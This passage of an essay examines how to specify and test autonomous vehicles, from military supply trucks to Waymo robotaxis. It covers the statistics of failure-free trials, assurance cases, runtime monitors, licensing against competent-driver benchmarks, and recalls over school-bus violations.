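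The number of decisions also matters. IANS cites a Washington Post report that the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Ten officers working all 24 hours could have given each target a little over 14 minutes. The report doesn't establish how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took, and anyone would need both figures before calling the review a human judgement.

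### Giving people a decision they can make

One reply is to make the decision earlier, when people have time to think. Devitt's advance control directives do this for whole missions, and a commander could do it for a single attack. She might approve a strike on the fuel depot between two and four in the morning if the weapon detects no more than three people within 200 metres. She has then weighed the possible deaths against the value of destroying the fuel herself, and the weapon only has to check the time and count the people within that distance.

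But her judgement can go out of date. The law requires attackers to cancel an attack if they learn that the facts have changed, for example that the tank crews have surrendered. A weapon beyond radio range can't receive that news, so her approval needs an expiry time. Two hours may be reasonable in a slow campaign but far too long when the front is moving.

Another reply is to narrow the task until the difficult judgement no longer arises. Kwik and colleagues point out that the proportionality test can be skipped where no civilians could be harmed, and that a weapon that is poor at distinguishing military from civilian objects may still be lawful if it operates only underwater. They also mention Iraq's inaccurate Scud missiles. Many countries condemned Iraq for firing them at Israeli cities, but the same missile might pass a legal review if its users fired it only at places without civilians.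 The restriction has to hold in practice, and fishing boats and divers also enter areas where underwater weapons might operate.

Where a person must decide during the operation, the army can maintain their skill by giving them ordinary cases as well as hard ones. If an uncrewed convoy's supervisors receive 200 routine questions a month, they could answer 20 without seeing the machine's suggestion and compare the answers afterwards. This slows a tenth of the answers, but it keeps the supervisors in practice and shows them where the machine tends to go wrong.

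The army should also measure how often its supervisors catch a mistake. In an exercise, it could plant 20 wrong recommendations among several hundred good ones, at the pace and workload of a real operation. If the supervisors reject only six of the 20, human review removes about 30% of the machine's errors, and any safety argument based on a higher figure is wrong. Better displays, fewer trucks per supervisor or more time for each decision might raise the figure. If it stays low whatever the army tries, the supervisors are mainly there to take the blame, and the army would do better to narrow the task or give it back to a crew.

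## Testing whether the requirements are complete enough

Passing every test shows that a system meets the listed requirements, but not that the list is complete, because testers use the same list to decide what to test and what counts as a failure. If no requirement covers funerals, they have no test for funerals, and they may record a trial as a success even though the army's supply truck drove past a line of mourners at 50 km/h.

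Negative requirements are the hardest to test. Tate and Sparrow give the example of a marksman. An army can show that he is able to hit a six-inch target at 400 metres by having him do it, and that he does so reliably by counting his hits over many shots. But no number of shots will show that he will never fire at a civilian. Armies don't ask for such evidence about an infantryman, but they may need it for an autonomous weapon.

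Weapons programmes' existing methods for managing risk concentrate on identified dangers with perhaps a 5% chance of occurring. These methods are little help in showing that catastrophes nobody has thought of are far less likely than that.

### Three million clean trials

Suppose the truck meets people on the road n times during testing and hits nobody. If its true chance of hitting someone is p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high value of p would make a clean record very unlikely. By convention, testers rule out any value that would give it less than a 5% chance, so the highest value they can't rule out is the one for which

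(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−np). That makes np about 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20, and so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean encounters, the testers can be 95% confident that the truck hits someone in fewer than 1% of encounters. If a human driver brakes too late once in 100,000 encounters, the testers need about 300,000 clean encounters to show that the truck does no worse. For a limit of one in a million, they need about three million.

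A hundred trucks that each encountered people ten times a day would take more than eight years to reach three million encounters. A single collision would raise the number needed to about 4.7 million. A software update arguably resets the count to zero, because the earlier encounters tested a different version of the software.

Armed forces accept limits this low for some equipment. Sparrow and colleagues point out that the US military fields explosives and propellants after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, or even one in ten million. Nobody could establish that by testing alone, so engineers combine tests with the considerable knowledge they already have about explosives. Tate and Sparrow compare autonomous systems with bridges, whose designers can calculate the load a bridge will carry before it is built. The designers of an autonomous truck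 have no comparable theory for predicting how it will behave in a village.

### Why the sample may be wrong

The 3/n rule also assumes that the test encounters are a fair sample of those the truck will face in service. The Department of Defense thinks the possible combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders, threats and friendly forces could easily number in the billions or trillions.

Testers don't always need to try every combination of conditions. Tyre makers can't test a car tyre on every mixture of surface, water and temperature, but they know which conditions matter, and they know that a tyre which grips well at 10°C and at 20°C will probably grip well at 15°C. They can therefore test a few well-chosen combinations and use statistics to estimate the rest. Tate and Sparrow argue that this won't work for autonomous systems, because nobody knows in advance which inputs matter or where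 a small change in one will cause a large change in behaviour. In the Department of Defense's example, a vehicle that seems to recognise stop signs may be stopping for a certain shade of red. It could pass a thousand tests with stop signs and then stop for a shop awning of the same colour.

Testers also don't know how often each situation will come up. Suppose the truck never hits anyone who is standing but hits half of the people lying on the road. If only one test encounter in ten million involves someone lying down, there is an 86% chance that the truck will hit no one in three million trials. In a town under shelling, one encounter in a thousand might involve someone lying down. The truck would then hit a person in one encounter in 2,000, which is 500 times the limit that the trials seemed to establish.

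Sparrow and colleagues expect the true frequencies to be unknown even without an enemy. An enemy who discovers the fault can make the failing case as common as they like.

The assumption that trials are independent is just as doubtful. Testing 100 trucks with the same software is like testing one driver on 100 roads. The shared faults that Sparrow and colleagues warn about can also stop a whole fleet on the same day. Suppose an army has 1,000 trucks, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one truck fails a day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is about one in ten million. Now suppose instead that all the trucks share a fault that a rare kind of fog triggers on one day in 1,000. The average is still one failure a day, but every truck fails on the foggy day and the hospital gets nothing.

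Buying software from two suppliers would help less than it seems. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 programs from one specification, and ran a million tests on each. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. If the specification leaves out funerals, both suppliers will probably leave them out too.

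### Looking for what nobody wrote down

Since more trials of the same kind won't reveal a missing requirement, testers have to search for it. One way is to let a computer choose the tests. *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate, 2019) describes the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed. The tool uses simulations of the autonomy software to build a statistical model of how performance varies with conditions. It then proposes extra tests where a small change in conditions causes a large change in performance, while still covering the other conditions. If the truck stops for people at noon and at midnight but not when the sun is low, this kind of search should find the problem much sooner than random runs.

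In 2018 Tate and Sparrow wrote that no such tool had become standard, but the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends automated searches for outliers and boundaries. These searches are good at finding bad combinations of conditions, but only conditions that the simulator's builders included. If the simulated villages have no market day, a search can't discover that the truck ignores a street that is empty on market day. A search also needs a score to tell good runs from bad ones, so someone must already have defined the failure.

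An experienced driver can recognise a failure that nobody has defined. In a trial that uses this ability, she watches recordings of an autonomous truck, each paused just before a decision, and says what she would do before she sees what the truck did. Suppose she and the truck differ in 40 of 500 encounters. Thirty of the differences may be matters of taste, and eight may be faults that an existing requirement covers. In the other two, the truck broke no rule, but the driver is appalled that it sounded its horn at a funeral. An interviewer can turn each of those two into a candidate requirement.

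If two drivers do this separately, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate roughly how many missing requirements neither has found. Suppose the first driver finds 20, the second finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second driver found half of the first driver's list, so perhaps she found half of all the missing requirements. That would make the total about 30, of which the pair have found 25. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if the drivers trained together and share blind spots, and it can't include gaps that none of the 500 encounters would expose.

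A truck can also do the right thing for the wrong reason, which would not lower its score or make a driver object. Tate wants testers to examine the reasons because they indicate how a machine will behave in untested situations. To do this, testers need instruments that record what the machine perceived, what it inferred and how it chose an action. Such a record could show whether a truck that drove past a wounded man had failed to see him or had seen him and carried on. Engineers would fix those faults in different places.

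Tate gives the example of NVIDIA's PilotNet, a neural network that steers a car using camera images. Researchers highlighted the parts of each image that most influenced the steering. The network made almost no use of the road surface and relied on features that showed where the road wasn't. A tester who knew this would want to try the network on a desert track with no kerb or verge.

Recording the machine's reasoning is most useful for finding a hidden dependence on something that was present in every test. It is much less likely to reveal a consideration the machine lacks, since a log that omits market day looks normal to anyone who doesn't know about it. The Department of Defense warns that testers may be overwhelmed by the data and still not understand the AI components. Sometimes testers can't get the data at all. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) report in *Trustworthy Autonomy*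 that several systems became black boxes to testers only because their makers treated the workings as proprietary.

Another approach is to search the argument for gaps. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is dependable enough to use in stated circumstances, with evidence for each step. It resembles Zave and Jackson's formula with the evidence attached. The claim that the supply truck hits nobody on the coast road might rest on four statements:

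- The detector reports anyone in the road within 60 metres (evidence: test results).
- The truck can stop within 25 metres at its permitted speed (evidence: measurements on a track).
- A supervisor answers calls within two minutes (evidence: records from an exercise).
- Nobody steps out from cover less than 25 metres ahead (evidence: none).

Once the last statement is written down, a reviewer who knows the road can point out that the stalls stand right at its edge on market days. The Department of Defense calls such a challenge a defeater and wants the case to include each one with an answer. The army could answer this one by having the truck slow down beside the stalls.

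Assurance cases expose unchecked assumptions, but not those that the reviewers share with the writers. Engineers can also write a persuasive case for a system they have already decided to deliver. That is presumably why engineers should, under a software standard that Tate cites, build the case as they make design decisions rather than use it to justify the result afterwards.

Some gaps will remain after all these searches, so engineers can add a simple program that monitors the main software and takes control if the truck crosses a limit. The Department of Defense calls this runtime assurance. For example, the monitor could hold the truck below 10 km/h whenever anyone is within 20 metres, even if the driving software commands a higher speed. The monitor can catch faults that nobody foresaw, but only if they break one of the limits it enforces. Each intervention also gives testers something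 to investigate, because it marks a moment when the driving software was about to do something its designers had ruled out.

The monitor can't enforce a limit that nobody has written. If it uses the same camera as the driving software, it will miss the same child. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, point out that engineers have to verify the monitor too. They recommend formal methods, which use mathematics to examine all of a program's possible states instead of a sample. They concede that some programs have too many states for this, but a short monitor is a much better candidate than a neural network.

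### Asking only for a competent driver

All this work attempts to describe what a good driver knows. Requiring a machine to drive as well as a competent person, without listing what that person knows, would be much easier. Societies already do this with people. A British driving examiner watches a learner for about 40 minutes, which are unlikely to include rare events such as a funeral procession or a riot, and a learner who passes may then drive for decades.

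Tate and colleagues proposed licensing autonomous systems on the basis of evidence. The authorities could restrict a licence to particular environments or missions. A machine that kept learning in service would need continuous certification, because it might no longer behave as it did when it first qualified. They also want to assess how the machine makes its decisions, which goes beyond a simple driving test.

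Porter and colleagues suggest a more gradual version for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. They compare it with the training of junior doctors. The machine learns all its skills, but the authorities first let it use only the least risky one, under supervision. While it works, it records what it would have done with its riskier skills. If those recorded decisions are good, the authorities let it use another skill or reduce its supervision.

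The supply truck might start by following a crewed truck and recording how it would have handled each crowd. This would collect a lot of evidence from real roads without endangering anyone. But the crowd never reacts to the supply truck's choices, so if it would have crept forward, the record can't show whether people would have made way or climbed onto the bonnet.

The Department of Defense's guidebook includes two related methods. With human performance standards, testers use the proficiency standards that operators already have to meet as a baseline for the machine. The department cautions that suitable standards may not exist, and that some need an expert to interpret them. With task-based certification, testers certify the machine one task at a time, and only for tasks it has been shown to perform. The army might certify the truck for surveyed roads in daylight a year before certifying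 it for villages.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the same comparison for cars. It requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2025 the government announced that it would allow pilot schemes for driverless taxi services from spring 2026 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

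UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, specifies how quickly a competent driver reacts and brakes. Its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge that another vehicle's movement is a risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. At 60 km/h, this driver needs about 42 metres to stop. If a lorry changes lanes and reveals a stalled car 45 metres ahead, the model driver stops in time, so an automated car should too. If the stalled car is only 35 metres ahead, the model driver hits it, so by this measure an automated car that also hit it would not be at fault.

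Testers can apply this model easily because it covers little more than reflexes, but a careful driver also slows down before there is anything to react to. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

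On those figures, the robotaxi hit her with less than a fifth of the energy that a car driven by a human would have. But the comparison is with a human driver who was also going 17 mph when the child appeared. With other children and a crossing guard nearby, a careful driver might already have slowed to 10 mph. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation that covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at the start and end of the school day.

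Critics of human benchmarks object that a machine may match people on the test and differ from them elsewhere. A short test works for people because their abilities tend to go together. Someone who can judge a gap at a roundabout has also been to funerals and knows how to drive near one, so a driving examiner doesn't have to test for that, but a machine can be excellent at roundabouts without knowing anything about funerals.

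Examiners could make the test longer, vary it and keep its contents secret. This prevents a developer from training the machine for the test, but the examiners still have to think of cases such as funerals. They could also inspect the machine's reasons, with the difficulties described above. The most convincing option is to license the machine only for what it has demonstrated, because this doesn't assume that one ability implies another, though regulators would again have to describe the conditions in which the licence applies. Regulators could also compare crash rates in service. They would soon notice a difference in common accidents, but for rare catastrophes they would again need millions of failure-free trials.

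One advantage of the human standard over a list is that it can cover situations nobody thought to list. If a truck scatters a funeral procession, a court can find that no careful driver would have done that, even though no rule mentioned funerals. A programme could include "drives as carefully as a competent person" as a catch-all requirement, so that a supplier can't defend bad behaviour by saying nobody had banned it. But a tester can't work out from that requirement what to try before the truck enters service.

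### Robotaxis and school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until it has finished loading or unloading. In autumn 2025 some of Waymo's cars stopped for such buses but drove on too early. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The cars also had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. For some time, the two behaviours caused no known problems together. Then a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus now treated themselves as blocking it and drove on to get out of its way.

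Each behaviour is sensible alone, but there was no ranking between them. This gap is much like the situational conflicts that checkers look for in SLEEC rules. A change in a different part of the software exposed it, so testers can't assume that an old requirement is safe because nobody has touched it. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 cars with the software had the defect.

Shared software makes it easier to repair a whole fleet. The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after an increase in such events, and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer ranks keeping out of another vehicle's way above staying still for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

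The violations continued. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This is the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents.)

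The car stopped and asked for help, as designers often want a machine to do when it is unsure. The failure was in expecting the person to answer correctly. A candidate requirement is that a remote assistant's answer can't send a car past a bus while the car's cameras still detect a stop arm. This would occasionally leave a car waiting behind something that only looks like a school bus, which seems a minor drawback.

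Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the robotaxi would have met a benchmark based on the drivers in that street. Waymo said in January that it was confident its safety performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers", according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). That may be true on average, but a careful and competent driver would still have waited.

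In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the 2025 update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every car had the fix. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. Waymo says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. If they met 2,000 a week for 20 school weeks without a violation, the 3/n rule would put the violation rate below about one in 13,000 encounters. But a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of violations, because police can issue a citation only after somebody records and reports the violation.

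Two more recalls in 2026, both by Waymo, followed a pattern similar to the supply truck's. In the first, according to NHTSA, cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. Waymo tightened the weather limits on where its cars could operate and updated their maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. In the second, cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving and, according to NHTSA, will update the software to detect and avoid these zones. In both cases Waymo narrowed the operating domain first because it could do so before working out how to strengthen the specification.

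The Austin school district asked Waymo for a similar restriction, to keep its cars off the roads while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman asks how a company should decide whether to stop operating once it has proof that its software is breaking rules in ways that would be moving violations for a human driver. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

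A programme can decide in advance when to restrict its vehicles. The army might rule that after two confirmed cases of a truck failing to stop for people, every truck with that software stays out of villages until engineers have found the cause and tested a fix. It should also name the officer who gives the order, and keep enough crewed trucks to supply the hospital in the meantime.
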